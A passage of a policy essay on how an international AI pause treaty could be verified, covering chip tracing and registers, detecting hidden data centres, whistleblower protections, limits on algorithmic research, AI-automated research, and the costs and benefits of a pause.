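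However, a run that only just broke the limit would be far from the frontier. The largest publicly estimated training run, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, used about 9.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, according to Our World in Data. That is 940 times the treaty's limit, and would take the same 1,000 chips about 75 years. To match it secretly in nine months, a country would need roughly 100,000 chips. Inspectors' work is therefore much easier if they mainly want to catch projects that could reach the frontier, but it gets harder as better algorithms reduce the computing power required.

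### Where control can fail

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from the principle that any collection of chips large enough to break an agreement must be under control. Chips can fall outside that control in three ways, and they treat each as a separate problem:

- Uncontrolled acquisition: somebody obtains newly made chips that never reach a monitored site.
- Hidden capacity: existing chips sit somewhere that inspectors do not know about.
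- Escape from control: somebody uses monitored chips for forbidden work.

In a comparison of eight sets of proposals, most of the attention had gone to preventing escape. This is understandable, since it is the most interesting engineering problem, but even perfect monitoring of declared chips would miss any chips that countries chose not to declare.

Governments have a crude remedy for uncontrolled acquisition (stop making AI chips) and for escape (cut the power), but none for hidden computing capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that verification is likely to fail there first. However, if inspectors can account for every new chip, they only need to find those that existed when the agreement began.

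### Tracing chips from the factory

The tracing would start with a few companies. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

Under the draft treaty, inspectors would follow each new AI chip through fabrication, testing, packaging and assembly until workers installed it at a declared site. As a basic check, they would compare the number of chips leaving one stage with the number arriving at the next. Inspectors could tell AI chips from the phone chips made in the same plants, partly by their large memory. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

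Checks could begin now, using people, cameras and sales records. A Cold War precedent is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors watch the gates of former missile plants and weigh, and in some cases x-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a missile. Chips are harder to monitor because they are small and it is difficult to tell what they can do by looking at them, so inspectors would have to work inside the chip plants.

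The treaty would normally let members sell chips to each other, but sales of chipmaking equipment would need approval from both the United States and China. The rules for equipment are stricter because a chip is useful for only a few years, whereas a country that built its own chip industry while in the treaty could keep making chips long after it left.

Tracing chips is probably the least intrusive of the inspectors' tasks. It reveals how many chips each company buys, which competitors would want to know, but very little about what the company does with them. However, it comes too late for chips already sold. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and the public estimates of China's chips in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* exclude smuggled chips. If somebody brought them together, even 100,000 H100s could break the treaty's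 limit in about seven hours.

### Registering and concentrating chips

Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each member would have to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, move it to a declared site if necessary, and submit a register. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, with serial numbers where possible, and members would update it every 90 days. They would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction, so that nobody could report chips as scrap and then repair them.

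Governments could monitor the chips without owning them. Large data centres could stay where they are and keep serving customers under supervision. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a monitored building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

Most of the chips should be quick to find because a few companies own most of them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Under the draft's appendix, governments would be expected to register clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. The two-year deadline is hard to reconcile with the 120 days in the treaty's text, but it is more believable for clusters small enough to fit in a cupboard.

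Counting chips and sealing rooms require no new technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, already uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals. Chips that report their own location would be less intrusive. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a chip could exchange signals with servers around the world, whose response times would show roughly where it was. Each chip would identify itself with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. The draft treaty relies on an estimate that developing mechanisms able to withstand tampering by a state would take two to five years.

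The register would be militarily sensitive. Scher and colleagues consider it an advantage that concentrated chips are easier to disable if a country breaks the agreement, but a general could reasonably see the register as a list of targets. The Soviet Union and the United States accepted that risk for nuclear weapons when they exchanged the coordinates of their declared strategic arms under START. Smaller countries would also object, because the treaty's technical body would pass everything it learned to Washington and Beijing.

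Inspections would also be more work for China than for the United States. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that about 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Chinese inspectors would therefore have far more buildings to visit.

### Confirming what the chips are running

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to distinguish permitted use of existing models from forbidden training. In permitted use, which developers call inference, a language model answers a question by passing text forward through its network, leaving its weights unchanged. In training, the chips also work backwards through the network to calculate how to adjust each weight. Inference and training use the same kind of arithmetic on the same chips, and from outside the building both appear as electricity going in and heat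 coming out.

Reinforcement learning blurs the difference further, because a model has to produce many answers, much as it would for customers, before the developer can reward the good ones. The treaty also permits small training runs, so an inspector who discovers a run still has to know how many FLOP it has used since it began, which no single reading of a power meter can show.

One approach is to make a data centre account for all its chips' time. The operator logs every job and shows that too little time is left over for a forbidden run. The accounting has to be very precise. OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s in December 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A 29-day run on 1,000 chips would use less than 0.06% of that fleet's time. An inspector who only compared the electricity bill with the declared work would almost certainly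 miss it, because ordinary breakdowns and idle time could easily explain a gap that small.

Sampling the log works much better. The inspector picks entries at random and runs the declared work again to see whether the results match. If a fraction *f* of the entries are false and the inspector checks *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false entry is

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

For the run hidden in OpenAI's fleet, *f* is about 1/1,740. Around 1,200 checks would give a 50% chance of catching it, and 5,200 would give a 95% chance. If each check covered one chip for one hour, eight chips could do all 5,200 within the month. This amount of checking is therefore feasible, provided that an hour's work can be rerun separately and a false entry always fails the test.

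The obstacle is secrecy, because an inspector repeating the work needs the company's code, data and model weights, and perhaps its customers' messages. The usual proposal is to rerun the work on a small cluster of chips that both sides have secured, so that neither can take anything out. Scher and Thiergart call that "a tall order". Developers would also have to design tests to detect fake jobs written to look genuine when rerun.

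Limiting the connections between chips would let inspectors restrict large-scale training without seeing anyone's code, though they would need access to the building. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust its weights, while a chatbot's answers are only text, which takes little data to send. Inspectors could therefore allow fast connections within small groups of chips and only slow ones between groups. The groups could still answer customers' questions, but they could not efficiently train a model together. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips, and think this would take only minor changes to existing technology.

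This is probably the most promising method for the near future, but it would not enforce a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by itself. At the speed in the worked example, a group of 128 chips would reach that limit in 226 days, so inspectors would have to make the groups smaller or check each one every few months. The method also depends on nobody finding a good way to train models over slow connections.

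A more ambitious design attaches a secure processor to each chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared work, and restrict which other chips that chip can communicate with. An enclosure would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

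Military data centres are the hardest case. The draft treaty would allow more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. This makes the treaty easier for generals to accept, but it also makes those sites the obvious place to cheat. Where inspectors cannot get enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Switching them off is reliable and reveals nothing, but the owner can no longer use them.

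Even a test that detected training perfectly would not show how permitted models were being used. They might be helping to design their successors, which an inspector could discover only by examining the work itself. In 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that existing models did not obviously seem capable of advancing the field much in this way. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's new code, which makes that assessment less reassuring.

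### Looking for undeclared sites

A large data centre is hard to hide. One with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts day and night, and its cooling plant is conspicuous for a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program for recognising data centres in satellite images that found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. The sample contained only four of the smaller sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their figure of 10,000 H100s rests on this one analysis. Intelligence agencies may well be able to detect smaller sites.

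The size of site that inspectors need to find depends on the treaty's limit. Four of the eight proposals in the taxonomy specify limits, which range from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. The table uses the speed from the worked example.

| Chips at the site | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Time to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Time to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | Appearance if nobody disguises it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
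| 100 | 289 days | 8 years | 790 years | Fits in a shipping container |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 79 years | Cooling equipment like a hospital's or hotel's |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years | Large cooling plant, mostly detectable by satellite |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 289 days | Detectable, and difficult to conceal |

A limit of 10<sup>27</sup> is much easier to police than one of 10<sup>24</sup>, because only a very large site could break it within a year, while a site that looks like any other commercial building could break the lower limit in a month. But the higher limit is above the estimate for GPT-6 Astra and would hardly have stopped anyone by the end of 2026. The lower limit provides a margin of safety, but inspectors would often miss violations of it. That may be tolerable, because the violations they missed would tend to be small.

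Deliberate concealment is more worrying. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. A site with 10,000 could perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about nine and a half months, roughly as much as some of the largest training runs of 2025.

Inspectors can also start from chip sales and trace the chips to their owners. Epoch AI's records cover the equivalent of 20.2 million H100s, of which the researchers could trace 15.7 million to the company that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that inspectors could trace much of the rest too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. This is a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A million chips would still be enough to match GPT-6 Astra's training in about 27 days, but they are very unlikely to all be in one place or under one owner.

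Electricity records help narrow the search. Unlike an office, a data centre uses roughly as much power at midnight as at noon. But so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories, so this pattern is only a reason to inspect a site. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has converted one into a data centre.

Countries would check suspicious sites in other countries through challenge inspections, an idea borrowed from the Chemical Weapons Convention. The host country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Meanwhile, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles as they left. Each country would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year. It would have approved the inspectors, who could report only what was relevant to the treaty. These limits would protect secrets reasonably well, although any visit to a military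 base reveals something.

A serious flaw in the procedure is that the executive council must approve each challenge inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block inspections of its own territory, the ones that matter most. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that other countries could treat a refusal to cooperate as evidence of a violation, as they do with nuclear weapons. That would put pressure on the refusing country, but the other side would suspect a violation without having confirmed it.

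### Protecting people who report violations

Employees can reveal what satellites cannot detect, such as false entries in a log or a training run inside a military base. A secret data centre needs builders, electricians, cooling engineers and suppliers as well as AI researchers, and some of them may be frightened of what they are helping to build.

The chance that someone reports a secret project depends heavily on how many people know about it. Suppose that each of them has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With 200 people, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 1 − 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 87%, compared with about 18% for 20 people. A government could lower this risk by picking a small, loyal team, but it would then find it harder to run a large site.

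The draft treaty would forbid members to dismiss, prosecute, threaten or imprison anyone who reports a violation in good faith. It would also override non-disclosure agreements, protect whistleblowers' relatives, and set up confidential channels that could accept anonymous reports. Other members would offer asylum and safe passage. Scher and colleagues also consider paying whistleblowers but warn that this could look like paying citizens to betray their country.

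Whistleblower programs need no new technology, so governments could start them immediately. They would work best against companies in countries with independent courts. A state hiding a project from the treaty's inspectors is unlikely to honor the treaty's protections for whoever exposes it, and asylum only helps people who can leave the country. Whistleblowers may also know military secrets unrelated to AI, which is a reason to have them report through a narrow, private channel rather than the press.

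### Combining six layers

Each of these methods can fail, so Baker and colleagues propose using several that fail for different reasons. Their report, subtitled "Six Layers of Verification", draws on the research literature and 18 expert interviews. It divides the inspectors' job into four parts: confirming that declared models and outputs came from the declared work, testing whether those models follow the rules, accounting for all of the known chips' time, and finding hidden chips. Each layer, if fully built, is meant to cover all four parts.

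| Layer | What it does | Ready now? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of their own activity | No | One side may not trust whoever made the chips |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides copy the data passing between chips | No | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments show whether declared work adds up | No | Trusted clusters must rerun some of the work |
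| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations | Largely | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Largely | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Yes | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

If a country makes its own chips, its rival may suspect that the chips' internal records are false. A network tap that both sides have inspected does not depend on those records, because it copies data after it leaves the chip. If someone defeated the tap, the power meters might show more computing than the operator had declared. If the instruments all showed nothing wrong because the forbidden work was happening in another building, an electrician who had worked there could still report it.

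How much the six layers of verification help depends on how independent they are. If each layer independently had a 50% chance of missing a violation, all six would miss it one time in 64. But inspectors can't attach a tap or a power meter to chips they haven't found. If a hidden site left only the three layers that rely on people and intelligence, all three would miss the violation one time in eight. The true chance would be higher if those layers failed together, since a government that had frightened its staff into silence would probably also have coached them for interviews.

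Still, inspectors do not have to be perfect. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of catching a breakout in time was just enough to deter one at the start of a pause. Three mediocre layers could comfortably exceed that if they produced evidence quickly enough for the other country to respond.

The six layers would be better suited to a pause that aims to stop frontier-sized runs than to enforcing the MIRI limit, which forbids everything above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Baker and colleagues designed them to oversee thousands of chips in use for several months, but even 2,000 chips used for two months would perform about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, four times what the draft treaty allows.

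The equipment could also do harm. A feature that lets inspectors disable chips remotely would be useful against a violator, but whoever controlled it could shut down another country's hospitals and banks if they relied on those chips. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. They also want verification to apply only to large-scale computing, so that it does not become a way to monitor everyone who owns a computer.

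They expect that a determined state could get around the chip-based layers, taps and sensors until engineers have made substantial progress. Some of that work has started. The hardware company Amodo is building a pilot system that combines network taps with the rerunning of declared work, according to its paper *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, written after the employees' statement of July 2026. The pilot runs on a single rack of Nvidia's H200 chips, which is far smaller than a data centre with 100,000 chips. A startup, Lucid Computing, is testing verification methods on racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded team tries to defeat these methods and publishes its results even when a method fails.

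## Restricting research as well as computing

Frontier AI could still advance through better algorithms even if inspectors accounted for every chip in the world and nobody trained a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the limit in the MIRI researchers' draft treaty.

### How a fixed cap loosens

Scher and colleagues assume that training efficiency triples every year. After two years, a training run at the limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would therefore achieve what takes 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP today.

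The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the study found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, an efficiency gain of about 2.7 times a year. The margin of error ran from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or from about 6.3 to 1.8 times a year.

Later estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put scores from many different tests on one scale and produced a central estimate of about 9 times a year for the most efficient models, with a range from 3 to 40. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60. The table applies three of these rates to the treaty's limit. The last column uses the estimate of 9.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

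| Yearly gain | Today's equivalent of a 10<sup>24</sup> run after two years | Time until such a run matches GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 6.2 years |
| 9 times | 8.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 3.1 years |
| 60 times | 3.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 1.7 years |

Ninefold is probably the better figure for planning, but all these rates come from years when companies were also using more compute. A cap might slow the gains, because some innovations help only in large runs. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a decade of progress that an earlier study put at 22,000-fold might amount to only a 20-fold gain in a run of 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP. This is somewhat reassuring, but the treaty's limit is a hundred million times larger.

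*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that compute had driven progress at the frontier far more than better algorithms had. A cap on compute alone should therefore greatly slow progress there. Below the frontier, however, the compute needed to reach a modest level of capability had fallen by a factor of up to 8,000. This result is more worrying for a long pause, because its members need to know how little compute somebody would need to reach a dangerous level, even if the frontier is moving slowly.

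### The enforcement breaking point

As the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, the treaty has to lower its limit, and eventually some control stops working. Koopmanschap and Barten define a policy's "enforcement breaking point" as the FLOP threshold, or an equivalent measure, at which it loses its effectiveness. Finding hidden data centres stops working first, at roughly 10,000 H100 chips if nobody disguises the site. Tracking chips from the factory and monitoring declared sites keep working at lower limits, because inspectors deal with each chip individually.

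Suppose that a dangerous model takes 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP to train today. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need about eight years to train it, so the control could still work if inspectors missed the site. If training efficiency tripled each year, the same site would need less than 11 months after two years. If efficiency instead rose ninefold each year, the site would need 36 days, and the control would have failed even though nobody had hidden any more chips.

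Better algorithms lower the limit that inspectors have to enforce, while better chips raise the point at which enforcement breaks down, because the same computing power fits into a smaller building. Scher and Thiergart estimate that computing per dollar improves by a factor of about 1.3 a year. Methods for training one model across many scattered sites also raise that point, since no single site then has to be large.

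Better detection would lower the breaking point, but the search quickly gets harder as data centres get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, about as much power as 10,000 H100s use. An estimated 10,000 to 30,000 sites draw more than 100 kilowatts, and millions of ordinary businesses have similar electricity use.

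The treaty lets people keep up to 16 H100s without registering them. To keep unregistered clusters from becoming more dangerous as algorithms improve, members would have to cut that allowance within two years to fewer than two chips if algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, or to a fifth of one chip if it rose ninefold each year. Soon after, they would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try.

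The alternative is to slow the research. Barnett argues that a halt of more than a few months would probably require some limits on research. He also considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse. Once thousands of people know a training method, a government can't take it back the way it can seize a smuggled chip.

### What the draft treaty would forbid

The treaty would restrict four kinds of research:

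- better training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways of training a model across scattered sites, or of evading the FLOP limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

A division of the treaty's technical body would classify each restricted activity as controlled, meaning governments monitor it, or prohibited. Members could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research, or help anyone else do it. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general capabilities.

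Each country would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, punish violations and receive reports of accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, perhaps with someone from the researcher's own government present. They could also track where those researchers worked and place auditors inside the riskiest organisations.

Restricting research is only feasible if there are few people to watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions know the basics. Inspectors could plausibly keep track of the technical staff and the conference attendees, but not the millions who know the basics, and an unknown person with an unusual idea would come from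 that last group.

The treaty proposal also suggests incentives for researchers. In 1994, governments set up the International Science and Technology Center to keep former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work. Governments could afford a similar program for AI researchers. Even at $1 million a year each, 5,000 researchers would cost $5 billion a year, about as much as ten frontier training runs at $500 million each.

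### Twenty-eight ways to check

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, June 2026) examines how one country could confirm that another was obeying such rules. Scher, who co-wrote the treaty, uses it as a framework but leaves open which research it would ban. He considers three kinds of violator: secret state projects, established companies that mostly obey the law, and rogue academics. For the checks that rely on chips, he assumes that inspectors have already found the vast majority of those chips.

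| Target | Mechanisms | Examples | Most useful, in Scher's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Interviews, search warrants, sting operations | Whistleblowers and intelligence gathering |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, advance registration of research plans | Automated review of code |
| Declared chips | 5 | Allowing only approved models to run | Checking training runs for new methods; monitoring what models are asked and answer |
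| Spread of models and knowledge | 3 | Securing algorithms and data | None singled out |

Research is hard to restrict because developing a new idea takes very little equipment. Scher cites an earlier finding by Barnett that developers could have produced about half the innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing capacity than eight H100s. The treaty lets anyone own twice that many without registering them, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster.

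Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret research team would eventually want a bigger computer. The biggest ones would be under inspection, which is why it is a good idea to check training runs for new methods. Inspectors would look for any relevant technique that was unknown when the treaty began. The team could still use its discovery on hidden chips, but not on the world's largest clusters.

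The law would reduce frontier research even without inspectors. Scher guesses that criminal penalties, stigma and the loss of investment would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, a threefold gain would take ten years instead of one. Research limits could therefore keep a compute cap useful for much longer, even if people often broke them.

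Several of the mechanisms are not ready. An AI system that reviews a company's code could report only violations and keep everything else secret, but inspectors would need proof that it had seen the right code and that nobody had fooled it. Scher remains uncertain how easy verification would be. He also does not settle how much a shortage of compute holds research back, which matters because a team that needs few experiments is much harder to catch. The treaty and the papers by Barnett and Scher all come from the same institute, so outsiders have yet to test much of this thinking.

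### When AI systems do the research

Interviews and whistleblowers can reveal secret research because people have to carry it out. If each insider has a 1% chance a year of reporting a secret project, replacing a team of 200 with five people who supervise AI agents would cut the yearly chance of exposure from 87% to 5%.

Automation also helps inspectors, because an AI system's research consists of text and code that pass through a chip. If the chip is monitored, another program could read all of it, which is impossible with a person's thoughts. Scher adds that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people. Many AI companies already scan their models' activity for prohibited uses. They could scan for AI research too fairly easily, though proving to a foreign inspector that the scan covered everything would be much harder.

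Automating research on unmonitored chips helps only the violator. Barnett notes that training a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it can take just a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and nobody knows how to verify that a developer has deleted every copy. A government with a stolen model and a small hidden cluster could use the model in place of human researchers, who might defect.

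Both authors would therefore rather stop developers from building models that can do AI research. Scher gives the example of a rule that would limit code to 5% of a model's training data and require the model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. Such a model would probably be bad at programming, so ordinary users would lose a great deal. The rule also wouldn't apply to models that already exist.

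### How much of the research AI already does

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated how often the company's agents complete research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate was 46% in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

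A success rate for single tasks overstates how much research agents could do alone. If a project consisted of five tasks in a row, each with an independent 46% chance of success, agents would finish it unaided only about 2% of the time. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI says humans are still central to AI development. But if the success rate for each task rose to 79%, agents would finish 31% of such projects, so their dependence on people could fall quickly.

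The evaluation group METR studied Anthropic from the inside and found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR also found that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers.

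A test by Epoch AI points the other way. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The test covered only one technique, but inventing a method is closer than monitoring a training run to what a research ban would target.

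These results are compatible if AI makes researchers faster without yet replacing them. In that case, rules aimed at people would still have worked reasonably well at the end of 2026. It may be hard to tell when such rules stop working. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' AI R&D abilities are also getting harder to measure.

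### Open science and the problem of definition

Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They defend it as necessary both because of the steady yearly gains and because progress sometimes jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A different approach to AI might need so little computing that it would fall outside the treaty's other controls.

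The transformer also shows why the rules would be hard to write. Google's researchers introduced it in 2017 in a paper about machine translation, which looks like the application-specific work that the treaty would encourage. To restrict it, a regulator would have had to foresee that it would lead to general-purpose AI. The treaty would create a standing body to rule on unclear cases and revise the categories as the field changes. Scher suggests that researchers could also register their plans in advance, but acknowledges that predicting where research will lead is inherently difficult. Flexible categories would also leave scientists unsure whether work that is legal one year might carry a prison sentence the next.

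There are precedents for restricting research, but not all are encouraging. American law has treated information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret by default since 1946, even when a private citizen produces it. The courts have never settled whether this is constitutional, because in 1979 the government dropped its case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that wanted to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb. The United States also restricted cryptography as a military technology until 1996, and online shopping and banking now depend on it. A more encouraging precedent is the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on voluntary guidelines that ruled out the most dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA.

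Frontier AI is already less open than the objection implies. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* found that some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability, which suggests that developers keep many of their best methods secret. A ban on publishing would therefore restrict the leading companies less than universities and open-source groups, which have done far less to create the danger.

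Officials could also misuse the monitoring. Scher warns of political repression and the suppression of legitimate research, and favours automated checks that involve a human only when something looks wrong. But Scher and colleagues argue that the current path carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That argument depends on superintelligence arriving soon and on its builders being able to control it, so anyone who doubts either point would have to justify the surveillance on other grounds.

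The case for accepting these drawbacks depends on how long the pause is meant to last. Over six months, algorithms would improve by a factor of about 1.7 at the threefold rate and 3 at the ninefold rate. The parties could allow for that by setting a slightly lower initial compute cap, without restricting research. If threefold annual gains continued throughout a 20-year pause, however, algorithms would improve by a factor of about 3.5 billion. Offsetting that would require a cap of about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in less than a second.

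## What a pause buys and what it costs

All this inspection and restriction would be worthwhile only if it made AI safer once development resumed. The case for a pause depends on three premises:

1. An advance in AI is less dangerous if safety research has had longer to prepare for it.
2. People would use the extra time for that research and for other precautions.
3. The pause would last long enough for their work to matter.

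If each of the three premises independently had a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be only about 34%. Even a successful pause would delay any benefits AGI might bring.

### Whether time makes AI safer

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates two kinds of danger. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in the world, and it builds up every month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how far capability advances, not how fast. During a pause there is no step hazard, but state hazard continues. If existing models carried a 1% chance of catastrophe each month, the chance over a year-long pause would be about 11%. On this account, a slowdown without extra safety research would increase the total risk, because developers would still take every dangerous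 step and the world would spend longer exposed to the models built along the way.

Extra time therefore helps only if safety research makes later models less dangerous. In Gan's example, a regulator caps the risk of catastrophe at about 1% a month and allows development to take 30 months instead of 18. Without protection, the final model would carry about 57 times the permitted risk, so researchers would have to halve the risk almost six times. If the developer put all its compute into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy could meet both the cap and the deadline.

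Gan fitted that productivity to the AI Futures Project's judgements because nobody has measured it. The first premise is plausible, since researchers have more to test and more ways to test it than they did a few years ago. But nobody can yet say how much a year's pause would improve safety.

### Whether anyone would use the time well

In September 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel answered Bernie Sanders's call for an immediate halt by asking "Pause to do what?" He argued that a halt could raise the risk of an AI takeover, according to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026).

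His question matters because two pauses that look the same to an inspector could have opposite effects on safety. The developer in Gan's example normally uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. If it moved the capability share to safety during a pause, safety would get 55%. But under one of the AI Futures Project's options, all the compute would serve customers, leaving none for safety research. An agreement should therefore specify where the freed compute goes as well as what must stop.

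A short pause may also leave too little time. *Pause For Thought* recounts that the organisers of a 2023 debate could not find anyone to argue for the six-month pause in the Future of Life Institute's letter. Most people thought the companies needed more than six months to prepare their next big models anyway, and expected the world to be more or less back where it started afterwards. The first objection is weaker now, since Anthropic had planned to begin pre-training its next model in November 2026 before it postponed the run. The second still applies to any pause that doesn't assign anyone work to do.

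### Whether it would last long enough

Gan's other model, in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives some idea of how long a pause would need to last. In it, a two-year joint pause lowers the risk of catastrophe from 80% to 7%, and a third year lowers it to 2.3%, so most of the benefit comes in the first two years. If development at full speed took 36 months instead of 18, the risk would still be 26% after a two-year pause and 10% after a three-year pause.

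The two countries in the main example could cooperate for only about 19 months, so they could get the largest gains but not every gain. These figures assume that safety research is as productive as the AI Futures Project thinks, so the third premise is no more certain than the first.

### A faster restart

A compute overhang is computing power that builds up during a pause and would allow a sudden jump when the pause ends. At Gan's growth rates, a developer's compute quadruples in a year, which doubles the speed of its research. Suppose a system would take 18 months to develop, but the developer stops work for the first 12 months while its stock of chips keeps growing. When it restarts at double speed, it needs only about 11 months to finish, so the year-long pause delays the final system by about five months. Better algorithms discovered in the meantime would shorten the delay further.

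But developers need not use all those chips to build stronger models. Gan shows that a developer starting a year late could follow its original schedule exactly by giving capability research one eighth of its compute instead of one half, and use the rest for safety. In the version of this plan that tolerates the least productive safety research, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers would lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, including everything in the first two years. If safety research is as productive as in Gan's main estimate, the developer could stop for 7.5 months and customers would lose only 4.1%.

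This answers the objection in principle, but inspectors would have to keep limiting capability research after the pause officially ended. Critics in 2023 doubted that governments would manage such a careful restart, and a company that had waited a year would lobby for a quicker one. Freezing the stock of chips would avoid most of this problem but would make existing AI scarcer.

### Studying old models

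Opponents of a pause argued in 2023 that alignment research needs new models. A pause would have left researchers testing their ideas on GPT-4 or weaker systems, which the opponents thought developers could already align fairly well. They argued that before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, researchers had nothing like a general-purpose system to study, and that their theoretical work had achieved little and had sometimes been misleading.

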